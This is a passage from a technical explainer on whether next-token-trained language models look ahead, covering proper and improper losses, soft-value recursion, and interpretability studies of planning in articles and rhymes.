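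### Predicting later tokens without the earlier ones

The proofs above also require each prediction to be conditioned on the tokens before it, including the earlier tokens of the same continuation. Some forms of multi-token training break this condition. They give the model several heads, or output layers, where one predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. Every head uses only the present context as input, so its prediction isn't conditioned on the tokens at the other heads' positions.

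In the two-token language, the second head predicts the second token without access to the first. Its best forecast is 0.2 for each of x, y and z and 0.4 for c. These are the correct marginal probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the second token averaged over all possible first tokens, but they don't determine the joint distribution. Multiplying the two heads' forecasts gives Ac a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and Bx, By and Bz 0.08 each, so texts that never occur receive a total probability of 0.48. Taking the most probable token from each head also produces Ac.

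The losses here are strictly proper, and each head is as accurate as it can be. The heads' log losses add up to 0.673 + 1.332 = 2.005 nats, compared with 1.332 for ordinary next-token prediction. The extra 0.673 comes from treating the two tokens as independent.

*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) gives an example with seven bits. The first four are independent coin flips. The last three repeat the first three if the fourth is 1, and are their opposites if it is 0. Once the first three bits are known, only two continuations are possible. Yet each of the remaining four bits, taken alone, is as likely to be 0 as 1, so separate heads that each predict one bit spread their probability evenly over 16 continuations, 14 of which never occur. The heads could ignore the first three bits without increasing their loss.

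To predict later tokens jointly, Ahn and colleagues condition each prediction on the real tokens before it, as in the chain rule. They point out that a model trained this way could rely on those tokens and revert to ordinary next-token prediction. To prevent this, they pass the tokens through a small separate module, so that the model's internal state at the current position has to carry more of the information. An ideal next-token predictor already has the right joint distribution, so any benefit comes from how the network learns.

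### Contexts that never occur

A context with zero probability has zero weight in the expected loss, so a model can reach the minimum expected loss whatever it predicts after that context. This matters because users can type prompts that the source of the training text would never produce.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this with a small model trained on texts made up of a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These texts follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that broke the second rule, such as ones beginning with "abaa", and checked whether its completions still followed the first. On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% did, although the loss did not favor either result. Two other models, one with extra training on helpful examples and one with extra training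 on misleading ones, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test texts but behaved very differently on these prompts.

Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. The argument from proper losses doesn't determine how a model continues an impossible prompt, so steering towards easy text after one wouldn't contradict it.

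If every text has some chance of occurring, only one set of predictions minimizes the expected loss, but rare contexts still have very little influence on it. Suppose a context comes up once in a million predictions, and the model gives the token that is certain to follow a probability of only 0.01. The loss in that context is 4.6 nats, but the average loss rises by less than 0.000005. Reizinger and colleagues study a simplified setting where a perfect predictor is capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in its prompt. They prove by construction that a predictor can lack this ability even when its KL divergence from the perfect one is arbitrarily small.

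Developers can reduce this freedom by training on contexts that the original text doesn't contain. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which alters the context, has the model predict the next token, and scores the prediction against the token that followed the original context. The loss can be any strictly proper one, such as the Brier loss. The best prediction in an altered context then depends on which original contexts could have led to it, and therefore on how the developers chose to alter them.

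## How later tokens enter an optimal next-token prediction

An ideal next-token predictor assigns the right probabilities to whole continuations. Those probabilities also determine the next-token probabilities, because the probability of a token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it. In the two-token language, the probabilities of the three texts that begin with A add up to 0.6, which is the probability that A comes first.

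A model could get this number without adding up continuations, by learning that 60% of texts begin with A. But most contexts in real text are new to the model, so it has no frequency to recall, and sometimes the only good way to predict the next token is to work out what comes after it. A commenter on *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* gave the example of a maze written out as text, followed by a request for the first step. To predict that step accurately, a model would have to find a path through the maze and output only the first step.

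### "A" or "an"

The same commenter gave a much smaller example, the English indefinite article. Writers choose "a" or "an" by the sound of the next word, so a model must predict the article before it has that word as input.

Suppose a text describes a zoo animal that is an orangutan with probability 0.4, or a tiger, a leopard or a zebra with probability 0.2 each. If the animal's name comes directly after the article, "a" has probability 0.6 and "an" has probability 0.4. This is the two-token language again, with "a" for A and "an" for B.

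A model that inferred nothing about the animal would have to rely on how often each article occurs in English, which the commenter put at roughly 95 to 5 in favour of "a". Its expected log loss on the article would be 1.229 nats, compared with 0.673 for a model that inferred the four probabilities. Inferring the animal therefore lowers a model's expected loss on the article alone.

The commenter tested this on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. One prompt described "a fierce predator from India, colored orange" and ended with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 favoured "a", as in "a tiger", and gave "an" a low probability. When the commenter forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger". Another prompt described a clever great ape from Indonesia. GPT-3 split its probability about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either one.

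The even split surprised the commenter, who had expected about 95 to 5 if GPT-3 ignored the animal and 5 to 95 if it inferred the animal correctly. The proposed explanation was that many people write "a orangutan", including on the websites of well-known organisations. If so, the split might be close to the true probabilities, but the comment doesn't include a count of how often each form occurs in the training text.

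These were informal trials of a model that is now several generations old, on a website so overloaded that each working completion took more than five attempts. The two prompts also differed in several words, and the commenter conceded that "colored orange" might make "a" more likely, and "clever great ape" might make "an" more likely, through word statistics alone, without any inference about the animal. A cleaner test would change only one artificial token at the start of the prompt to switch between a word that begins with a vowel and one that doesn't.

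A commenter in the thread accepted that GPT-3 was probably inferring later tokens, but saw no sign that it would incur a higher loss on "an" to do better on "orangutan".

### Three properties that people call non-myopic

The participants disagreed partly because they used "myopic" for different things. It helps to separate three properties that a language model might have.

A language model thinks about the future, in a loose sense, when it computes something about later tokens while predicting the next one. For example, it might predict "an" by first inferring that the word after it will be "orangutan". An ideal predictor needs this kind of computation or another that gives the same answer.

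A model can also trade accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position to improve later predictions as well as the next one. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely to be "is", which takes little computation to predict. A model could use the spare computation to look up the tower's location in case it comes up later. When capacity is scarce, this preparation can make the next prediction slightly worse. An ideal predictor doesn't make this trade, because it is already as accurate as possible at every position.

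In the zoo example, a model that steers towards predictable text would raise the probability of "an" above 0.4, because only one animal can follow it. A model that trades accuracy between tokens may also get the probability of "an" wrong, but there is no reason to expect its error to favour the article with the easier continuation. When the training text is fixed, raising the probability of "an" doesn't make "orangutan" appear in it more often.

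The claim that greedy and lookahead prediction coincide allows a model to think about the future to any extent. It implies that an ideal predictor doesn't steer, but it doesn't settle how much a limited model trades accuracy on some tokens for accuracy on others. The 2022 post's definition of non-myopia covers both trading and steering, so someone who finds a poor next-token prediction still has to find out which of the two caused it.

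### Soft value

Blondel and colleagues, whose conversion between next-token and joint distributions appeared in the previous section, also worked out how the future enters the scores behind each prediction. They compare two kinds of model. An **energy-based model** gives every whole text y a score R(y), which can be any number, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp R(y) / Σ exp R(y′),

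where the sum covers all possible texts y′. An ordinary language model is **autoregressive**, which means that it scores one token at a time. It turns the scores of the possible next tokens into probabilities in the same way, but its sum only covers the vocabulary.

An energy-based model looks ahead by construction because it assigns scores to complete texts. It reproduces the two-token language if Ax, Ay and Az each have a score of 0 and Bc has a score of ln 2, or about 0.693. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

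We can always split each text's score into immediate scores, one for each token, because we can assign the whole score to the last token. Here A, B, x, y and z get 0, and c gets 0.693. A model that used only the immediate scores would give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, because their immediate scores are equal.

To correct this, Blondel and colleagues add the soft value of what follows. Let r(h, t) be the immediate score of token t in context h, and let ht be the context with t added. The corrected score q and the soft value V are then

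q(h, t) = r(h, t) + V(ht),

V(h) = ln Σₜ exp q(h, t),

except that the last token of a text has q = r, since nothing follows it. The soft value of a context is thus the logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores of all its continuations. It behaves like a softened maximum. It is never below the score of the best continuation, and it rises further above that score when other continuations are nearly as good.

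Each soft value depends on later ones, so the calculation starts at the end of the text and works backwards.

| Context | Scores q of the possible next tokens | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 0 for each of x, y and z | ln 3 = 1.099 |
| After B | 0.693 for c | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| Start | 0 + 1.099 for A, 0 + 0.693 for B | ln 5 = 1.609 |

The exponentials of the scores for A and B are 3 and 2, so A gets its true probability of 3/5. The soft value at the start, ln 5, is also the logarithm of the total that the energy-based model divides by.

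With the average score held fixed, this kind of lookahead raises a token's probability when its continuations are less predictable, whereas steering would lower it. The soft value equals the average score of the continuations plus their entropy. The entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. After A, the average score is 0 and the entropy is 1.099. After B, the average score is 0.693 and the entropy is 0. A has the higher soft value because it has three continuations, even though these make the second token harder to predict.

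### A one-to-one mapping

The recursion also works in reverse. The immediate score is the next-token score minus the soft value of what follows: r(h, t) = q(h, t) − V(ht). Each set of immediate scores therefore corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, and the two models give every text the same probability.

In reinforcement learning, the training of systems through rewards, this recursion is called the soft Bellman equation. In general, researchers must solve it by repeated approximation, because a system can return to an earlier situation. A text only gets longer, and Blondel and colleagues assume a maximum length, so working backward once from that length gives the exact answer. They show that in this setting the equation follows from the chain rule.

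The mapping is between scores, and different scores can produce the same probabilities. Suppose an ideal model for the two-token language uses the logarithms of its probabilities as scores: −0.511 for A, −0.916 for B, −1.099 for each of x, y and z, and 0 for c. The exponentials of these scores add up to 1 in every context, so every soft value is zero and the immediate scores equal the next-token scores. The model makes the same predictions as before, but the recursion no longer adds anything for future tokens because the immediate scores of A and B already account for what follows them.

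The recursion shows how a correct next-token score relates to later tokens, but it doesn't show that a network computes a soft value as a separate step. In a summary for general readers, Blondel and colleagues write that a model which predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its entire response in advance. The "as if" matters because their result is about the probabilities a model outputs, not how it computes them.

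Converting whole-text scores to next-token scores also takes far more computation than the reverse. It requires visiting every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so nobody could run the recursion explicitly for texts of ordinary length. Converting next-token scores to the score of a given text takes a number of steps proportional to the text's length times the vocabulary size.

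### The same minimum for both models

Training on existing text avoids computing the sum over continuations. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest expected log loss is the same for both kinds of model, and that the recursion turns the best immediate scores into the best next-token scores. The scores of a next-token model that reaches this minimum therefore account for possible continuations.

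The addition formulas in the previous section compared two ways of scoring the same next-token predictor. This result compares the best next-token predictor with a different kind of model, which can read a complete text in both directions before scoring it. The second model can't do better than the first, provided that training can set every score freely. The proof covers only the log loss.

They also show that if every next-token score is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε. At each position, the score of any token is off by at most ε, and so is the logarithm of the total used to normalise the scores, so no token's log-probability is off by more than 2ε. The divergence at that position is an average of these differences, so it is also at most 2ε. The addition formula for the KL divergence then sums these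 divergences over at most T positions.

The bound is often very loose. If a model's score for A is 0.1 too high and its other scores are correct, it gives A a probability of 0.624. The KL divergence from the true distribution is then about 0.0012, while the bound is 0.4. For a text of 500 tokens, the bound is 10 nats even if every score is within 0.01 of the correct value, so it guarantees little about long texts.

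To check the theory, Blondel and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with 3,633 and 76,609 parameters, on artificial languages. One language had 8 tokens and texts of length 4, or 4,096 possible texts, and another had 4 tokens and texts of length 8, or 65,536. Because these languages are so small, they could compute the expected loss exactly by going through every text. The next-token model could read only the tokens before the current position, while the energy-based model read the whole text and gave it one score.

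Both kinds of model approached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The next-token models were slightly less sensitive to training step size. In one set of runs, where a single text had almost all the probability, the KL divergence went to zero but the scores didn't converge. This is expected, because such a text's probability stays near 1 over a wide range of scores.

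The tests support the theorem in the setting it describes, but they differ greatly from training on natural language. The models trained on the exact probability of every possible text, so they never had to generalise from a sample.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of equal minima applies in what they call function space, where a model can represent any table of scores, however large. A real next-token model has to compute both the immediate score and the value of everything that might follow, using only the text so far. An energy-based model only has to score a complete text, which may be easier to learn. They leave the question of how much easier to future work.

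Some researchers have argued that next-token training is myopic and that this explains why models sometimes fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the minimum of the loss already includes lookahead, so the failures must come from not reaching that minimum. Their theorem supports this for the log loss, but it can't show how close any particular model is to the minimum.

### Later words inside trained models

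The theory allows a network to predict well without representing later tokens in any recognisable form. To find out whether trained networks do represent them, researchers have looked at the numbers that a model computes internally at each position.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment with artificial data. The data come from a process called Mess3, which moves at random between three hidden states and emits symbols along the way. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they determine the probability of every possible future sequence of symbols, not only the next symbol. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal.

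The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, at every position of every input. They then looked for a linear projection of these numbers onto a plane that matched the belief states. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was better when the loss was lower. The network had therefore learned the information needed to predict the distant future, although its training loss measured only its predictions of the next symbol.

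The choice between "a" and "an" remains a popular test for natural language. *we found an neuron in gpt 2* reports that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, was crucial for predicting "an". The neuron's weights matched the model's internal code for the token "an", so it seems to belong to the last stage, where the model outputs the article. The researchers had trouble finding a prompt for which the smallest GPT-2 made "an" its top prediction. They acknowledged that they still could not fully explain how GPT-2 chooses the article.

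*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces an earlier stage of the process in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. It looks for features, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, and follows how they influence one another. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article "an" and fed into features that made "an" more likely. When the model predicted "an" correctly, more of the influence on its prediction tended to pass through features for the later word.

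The experiments also covered "is" and "are", where the verb must agree with a later answer, and the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which depend on the gender of the noun that follows. On "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer when asked for it but still predicted the wrong verb. They could have had a lower loss on the verb if they had used that answer to predict it, so the error is a failure to reach the optimum rather than a sign of steering.

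### Planned rhymes

An article depends on the next word or two, but in rhyming verse a word can depend on one at the far end of the line. In an earlier qualitative study of couplets, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

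When the researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some of the features.

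In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler methods that they could apply to many models. They studied rhymes and answers to questions, and report that they could change a model's rhyme, such as "-ight", or its answer, such as "whale", by altering its internal activity.

Interventions like these give stronger evidence of planning than finding information about a later word in a model's activity, because they show that the activity affects the output. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is an assistant whose developers trained it further after next-token prediction, so the study of its rhymes can't show by itself that next-token training was enough to produce the planning.

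### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead a model's internal states carry information, and whether they also carry information about continuations the model doesn't write. They were wary of the common approach of training a second, smaller model (a probe) to read information out of the first, because the probe may compute part of the answer itself and can find information that the first model never uses.

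Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed groups of a model's internal states into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes from different parts of the text. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-token language, the mutual information between the two tokens is 0.673 nats, which equals the extra loss from predicting them separately. The researchers compared the codes for states before the model writes anything with those for states at later positions. If the early states contain information about the distant future, the mutual information should stay high at those later positions.

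They applied this to an artificial grammar, to path-finding problems and to natural text. The information reached beyond the next token where the task required it, and stayed close to the next token where only local grammar mattered. The internal states also kept information about correct answers that the model didn't give, though how much varied by task and model. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly more forward-looking than ordinary next-token training did.

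This fits the idea that next-token training leads a model to look ahead as far as the next prediction requires. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Its value depends on the number of codes they allow, so they compare values only within the same experiment. The method also averages over many texts, so it can't show whether a model planned a particular sentence.

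### Stored plans and repeated predictions

Clear evidence that a model represents a later word doesn't establish that it is following a stored plan. A model may infer "orangutan" when it predicts "an", then infer it again at the next position from the context, which now includes "an". The text would look the same if the model had inferred the word once and reused it, and researchers would find the word represented at both positions in either case.

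To tell these apart, researchers can keep the intervening words fixed, change the internal activity at an early position, and measure the effect on a later word. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for the carrot couplet. Changing the features at the line break changed the probability of the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The model seems to have used a result it had computed earlier, at least in that couplet. The 70% figure is weaker evidence for a stored plan because the model rewrote the whole line in those tests, and the new words could have led to the new ending by themselves.

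A stored plan still wouldn't be evidence of steering. If human poets choose their rhymes before writing the line, a model that imitates them well may need to do the same to give each word its true probability. To detect steering, researchers would have to compare a model's probabilities with the true ones and check whether the errors favour tokens with more predictable continuations. Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, but researchers can calculate them exactly for an artificial process such as Mess3.

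## Losses that are not proper

Developers sometimes train language models with losses that are not strictly proper, usually because the resulting models do better on some test. Even an ideal model trained this way does not output the true probabilities. Whether greedy and lookahead prediction also differ depends on what the loss scores during lookahead training.

If lookahead training adds up the losses on several tokens of a real text, greedy and lookahead prediction agree for an ideal model even when the loss is improper, because each prediction affects only its own term in the sum. They can disagree only if lookahead training scores the whole continuation as a single outcome. In that case, a strictly proper loss still leads to the true probabilities under both kinds of training, but an improper loss can lead to two different forecasts.

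### The linear score

The disagreement is clearest under the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For the first token of the two-token language, she maximizes her expected score by giving A a probability of 1.

If the linear score applies to whole texts, her expected score is 0.2 times the total probability she gives to Ax, Ay and Az, plus 0.4 times the probability she gives to Bc. Her best report is now Bc with certainty.

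| Forecast | Expected score on the first token | Expected score on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of A, then x, y or z | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True probabilities | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Certain of Bc | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The whole-text forecaster is steering when she prefers B because c is sure to follow it. She accepts a lower score on the first token to get a higher score on the whole text. If three equally likely tokens could follow B, each text beginning with B would have a probability of only 0.133, and her best forecast would begin with A instead.

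The linear score is in current use. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a paper on training models with long written-out reasoning, describes it as a recently popularised loss for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied it as one member of a family of losses,

L(p, i) = (1 − pᵢ^α) / α.

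At α = 1 this is the linear score turned into a loss, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the log loss. For α between 0 and 1, the best forecast is each true probability raised to the power 1/(1 − α), with the results rescaled to add up to 1. This follows from the condition for a minimum used earlier for local losses, which here requires qᵢ × pᵢ^(α−1) to be the same for every outcome i.

At α = 0.5 the power is 2, so the forecast is proportional to the squares of the true probabilities. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so A gets 0.36/0.52 = 0.692. Squaring the probabilities of the four texts instead gives 0.04 three times and 0.16 once, so A gets 0.12/0.28 = 0.429.

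| α | Best probability of A, token by token | Best probability of A, whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (log loss) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.581 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.429 |
| 1 (linear score) | 1 | 0 |

The disagreement therefore grows steadily as the loss moves away from the log loss. Li and colleagues define their objective as a function of the probability of the whole response, then equate it with a sum over the response's tokens. The two are equal for the log loss but not for the rest of the family. Their gradient formulas follow the sum, so their training corresponds to the token-by-token column and does not reward an ideal model for steering.

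The experiments compared the log loss with the linear score on tasks for which the models had different levels of prior knowledge. In the puzzles in the last row, a model has to read large letters drawn with keyboard characters.

| Model and task | Log loss | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five mathematics tests | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, the same tests | 6.49 | 10.56 |
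| LLaMA-3.1-8B, average of ten medical tests | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, letter puzzles, exact answers | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how strongly each loss corrects a model. If the model gives the real token a probability of p, the correction to that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p under the log loss and to p(1 − p) under the linear score. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the linear score's correction is a hundred times weaker. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the real tokens of the mathematics data an average probability of 0.81, and the few with very low probabilities seem to have been mostly noise. On the letter puzzles the average was about 0.01, so a model trained with the linear score learned almost nothing.

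A log loss that skips every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well on the mathematics tests, averaging 38.16 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It is also improper, because a forecaster who is certain of A has no loss if A occurs and none if B occurs, since B is skipped. The gains probably come from ignoring unlikely tokens. They do not show that the models' probabilities became more accurate, because the tests measure only whether answers are correct.

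### Scheduled sampling

An objective can also be improper when the loss on each token is the ordinary log loss. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling to deal with a weakness of teacher forcing. A model that has seen only real contexts during training may write an unusual token when generating text, and then have trouble continuing from it. Scheduled sampling exposes the model to its own output during training, as follows:

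1. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the log loss compares the prediction with the real token.
2. With probability ε, the real token joins the context. Otherwise, the procedure samples a token from the model's prediction and adds that instead.
3. The model predicts the following token from this context, but the correct answer is still the token in the real text.

Training begins with ε = 1, which is teacher forcing, and lowers ε towards 0. The method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning competition. Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the method's objective is improper.

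His proof uses texts of two tokens. Write q₁ and p₁ for the true and predicted distributions of the first token, and q₂ for the true distribution of the second token averaged over all first tokens. With unlimited data, the expected loss is a constant plus

KL(q₁ ‖ p₁) + ε Σₜ q₁(t) KL(q(· | t) ‖ p(· | t)) + (1 − ε) Σₜ p₁(t) KL(q₂ ‖ p(· | t)).

The second term covers the cases in which the real first token stays in place, and the third covers those in which the model's token t replaces it. In the third term, the real second token is one that followed the real first token, which is no longer in the model's input. Whatever t is, the target is therefore q₂, the distribution of the second token when the first is unknown.

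When ε is 0, only the first and third terms remain. Both are zero if the model gives the first token its true probabilities and predicts q₂ after every first token. In the two-token language, such a model predicts c with probability 0.4 and x, y and z with 0.2 each, whether the first token was A or B. Separate output heads produce the same forecast when none of them sees the others' tokens, so again 0.48 of the output is text that never occurs, such as Ac.

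When ε is between 0 and 1, the optimum lies between the true distribution and this one. If ε is 0.5 and the first-token probabilities are correct, the best probability of c is 0.2 after A and 0.7 after B, and 24% of the output is impossible.

The third term weights each context by the model's own probability for it, which violates the argument's second premise. A model could therefore lower its loss slightly by changing its first-token prediction. At ε = 0.5, the formula is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 0.61. Training that treats the sampled tokens as fixed inputs does not account for this effect, so A stays at 0.6.

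Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the preceding text. Such a model recovers easily from its mistakes because its predictions don't depend on them. He suggested that the method may have succeeded in the competition because the developers stopped training before the model got close to this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a different solution to the same problem, also stated that scheduled sampling helps on some tasks but does not recover the true distribution.

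### Label smoothing

Label smoothing deliberately changes the target. Developers use it to keep models from becoming overconfident. Instead of treating the real token as certain, the loss treats it as having a probability of 1 − s and spreads the remaining s evenly over the vocabulary. Shao and colleagues, who trained models with several strictly proper losses, show that this has the same effect as replacing the true distribution q with a mixture. For any strictly proper loss and a vocabulary of m tokens, the best prediction is

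(1 − s)qᵢ + s/m.

If the model has reached the optimum, subtracting s/m from each probability and dividing the result by 1 − s recovers the true distribution.

The two-token language has a vocabulary of six tokens. With s = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.54 + 0.1/6 = 0.557 and B a probability of 0.377. A lookahead version would smooth over whole texts instead, mixing the true distribution with a uniform distribution over all 36 pairs of tokens.

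| | True probability | Smoothing each token | Smoothing whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as the first token | 0.600 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| c after B | 1 | 0.917 | 0.963 |
| The text Bc | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| All texts that never occur | 0 | 0.126 | 0.089 |

The two methods agree on the first token, because an even spread over pairs is also an even spread over first tokens, but they differ on the second. Smoothing whole texts is like replacing one text in ten with random tokens. Random texts begin with B less often than real ones do, so a text that begins with B is more likely than average to be real, and smoothing whole texts smooths its second token less.

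The gap between smoothing each token and smoothing whole texts widens with length. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (2023) points out that a model trained with token smoothing of s gives a correct sequence a probability of about (1 − s) to the power of its length. If only one text of 20 tokens is possible, smoothing each token by 0.1 gives that text a probability of about 0.12, while smoothing whole texts by the same amount gives it 0.90.

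*DC-MBR* (2022) found a similar effect in machine translation. Label smoothing made the models only slightly less confident about individual tokens, but it moved many poor translations to the top of the sentence-level ranking.

Smoothing over every possible text is impractical because there are too many, as *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems* (2020) notes. *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models* (2018) approximates it by sampling alternative texts from a distribution centred on the real one. Its whole-text loss mixes the log loss on the real text with the average log loss on the sampled texts. The paper also applies token smoothing to the sampled texts.

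### Focal loss

The focal loss reduces the weight of outcomes that a model already predicts well. Researchers introduced it for object detection, where easy examples greatly outnumber hard ones. Its formula is

L(p, i) = −(1 − pᵢ)^γ ln pᵢ,

where γ is zero or more. At γ = 0 it is the log loss. At γ = 2, a probability of 0.9 for the outcome that occurred reduces the loss to a hundredth of the log loss, while a probability of 0.1 reduces it only to 81%.

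Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. They also prove that the forecast that minimizes expected focal loss never reverses the order of the true probabilities, so its top choice is the most likely outcome. With two outcomes, this forecast is underconfident unless the outcomes are equally likely or one is certain. In the two-token language, where the true probability of A is 0.6, the forecast at γ = 2 gives A a probability of 0.538.

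It can also be overconfident when there are many outcomes and even the top probability is small, which matters for language models because their vocabularies are large. But a top probability above 0.5 is always too low unless it is 1.

To recover the true probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues divide each predicted probability v by

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At γ = 2, φ is about 0.522 for 0.538 and 0.673 for 0.462. The two quotients are 1.03 and 0.69, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4.

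The correction assumes that the model has reached the optimum. It almost eliminated the error in a test with artificial data, and it helped on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. But with ordinary training on CIFAR10, another set of photographs, it made the probabilities less accurate. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted and become overconfident, and that the correction removed the effect of the focal loss, which had been offsetting part of that overconfidence.

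The focal loss preserves the order of single tokens but can reverse the order of whole texts. Suppose that a text begins with A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. A is followed by x with probability 0.7 and y with 0.3, and B is always followed by c. Ax then has probability 0.42 and Bc has 0.40. An ideal model trained with the focal loss at γ = 2 gives A 0.538 and x about 0.58 after A, so it gives Ax 0.31 and Bc 0.46. The top token at each step is still correct, but the model ranks Bc above Ax. This happens only because the model is underconfident at both steps of Ax and at just the first step of Bc.

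### Rewards for guessing the next token

Since 2025, several groups have turned next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task. The model writes out reasoning before each prediction, and the real text determines its reward.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) trains a model to end its reasoning with a guess at the next token. The model receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the real text and 0 otherwise. If it guesses A with probability g, its expected reward in the two-token language is 0.6g + 0.4(1 − g), which is the linear score of its distribution over guesses. This is highest when g = 1, so an ideal model always guesses A and the objective is improper. The researchers also prompt the model for the most probable next token, so they were not trying to obtain a probability forecast. They set to zero the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model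 and the usual bonus for varied output, so no term in the objective favours a spread of guesses.

A guess may contain several tokens, but a correct guess earns a reward of 1 regardless of its length. Guessing Bc earns 0.4 on average and guessing A earns 0.6, so allowing longer guesses creates no incentive to steer towards B.

Dong and colleagues also tried a denser reward, in which a wrong guess earns the probability the model assigned to it. Taken literally, this is worse than the linear score, because a model earns the full reward by being certain of any token, even a wrong one. They report that this reward performed comparably to the main method, which suggests that their training stopped well short of this optimum.

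They started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained it on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, and measured how often its top prediction was correct.

| Method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reasoning | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

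On average, the trained model was as accurate as a starting model more than twice its size. But the reward measures accuracy, and a model can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward based on the log loss. The model writes a thought and then gives probabilities for the next token. Its reward is

ln p(real token | context, thought) − ln b(real token | context),

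where b is a baseline that predicts without a thought. The baseline is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model. For a given thought and baseline, the average reward equals the baseline's expected log loss minus the model's. The first part does not depend on the model's current prediction, so the reward is highest when the prediction is the true distribution. The objective is strictly proper.

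The model samples its thoughts, and the reward scores each resulting prediction separately. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and half the thoughts lead to a prediction of 0.9 and the other half to 0.3. The average of these predictions is 0.6, which would have an expected log loss of 0.673, but scoring each prediction separately gives an average loss of 0.925. The reward is therefore highest when every thought leads to the true probabilities. But training adjusts the model only through the tokens of its thoughts and treats the reward as a fixed number. A proper objective does not ensure that this procedure reaches the optimum.

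RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, from 30.32 to 36.03 on a set of mathematics and science tests. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it to only 30.85. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the model with their own version of Reinforcement Pre-Training. When both methods used the same amount of text, RLP scored 43.35 and Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 41.69. When they used the same amount of computation, the scores were 42.86 and 35.68.

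RLP also gives partial credit for every prediction, while Reinforcement Pre-Training gives nothing for a near miss and uses a second model to choose which tokens to train on, so the difference should not all be credited to the proper reward. None of the tests measured the accuracy of the models' probabilities.

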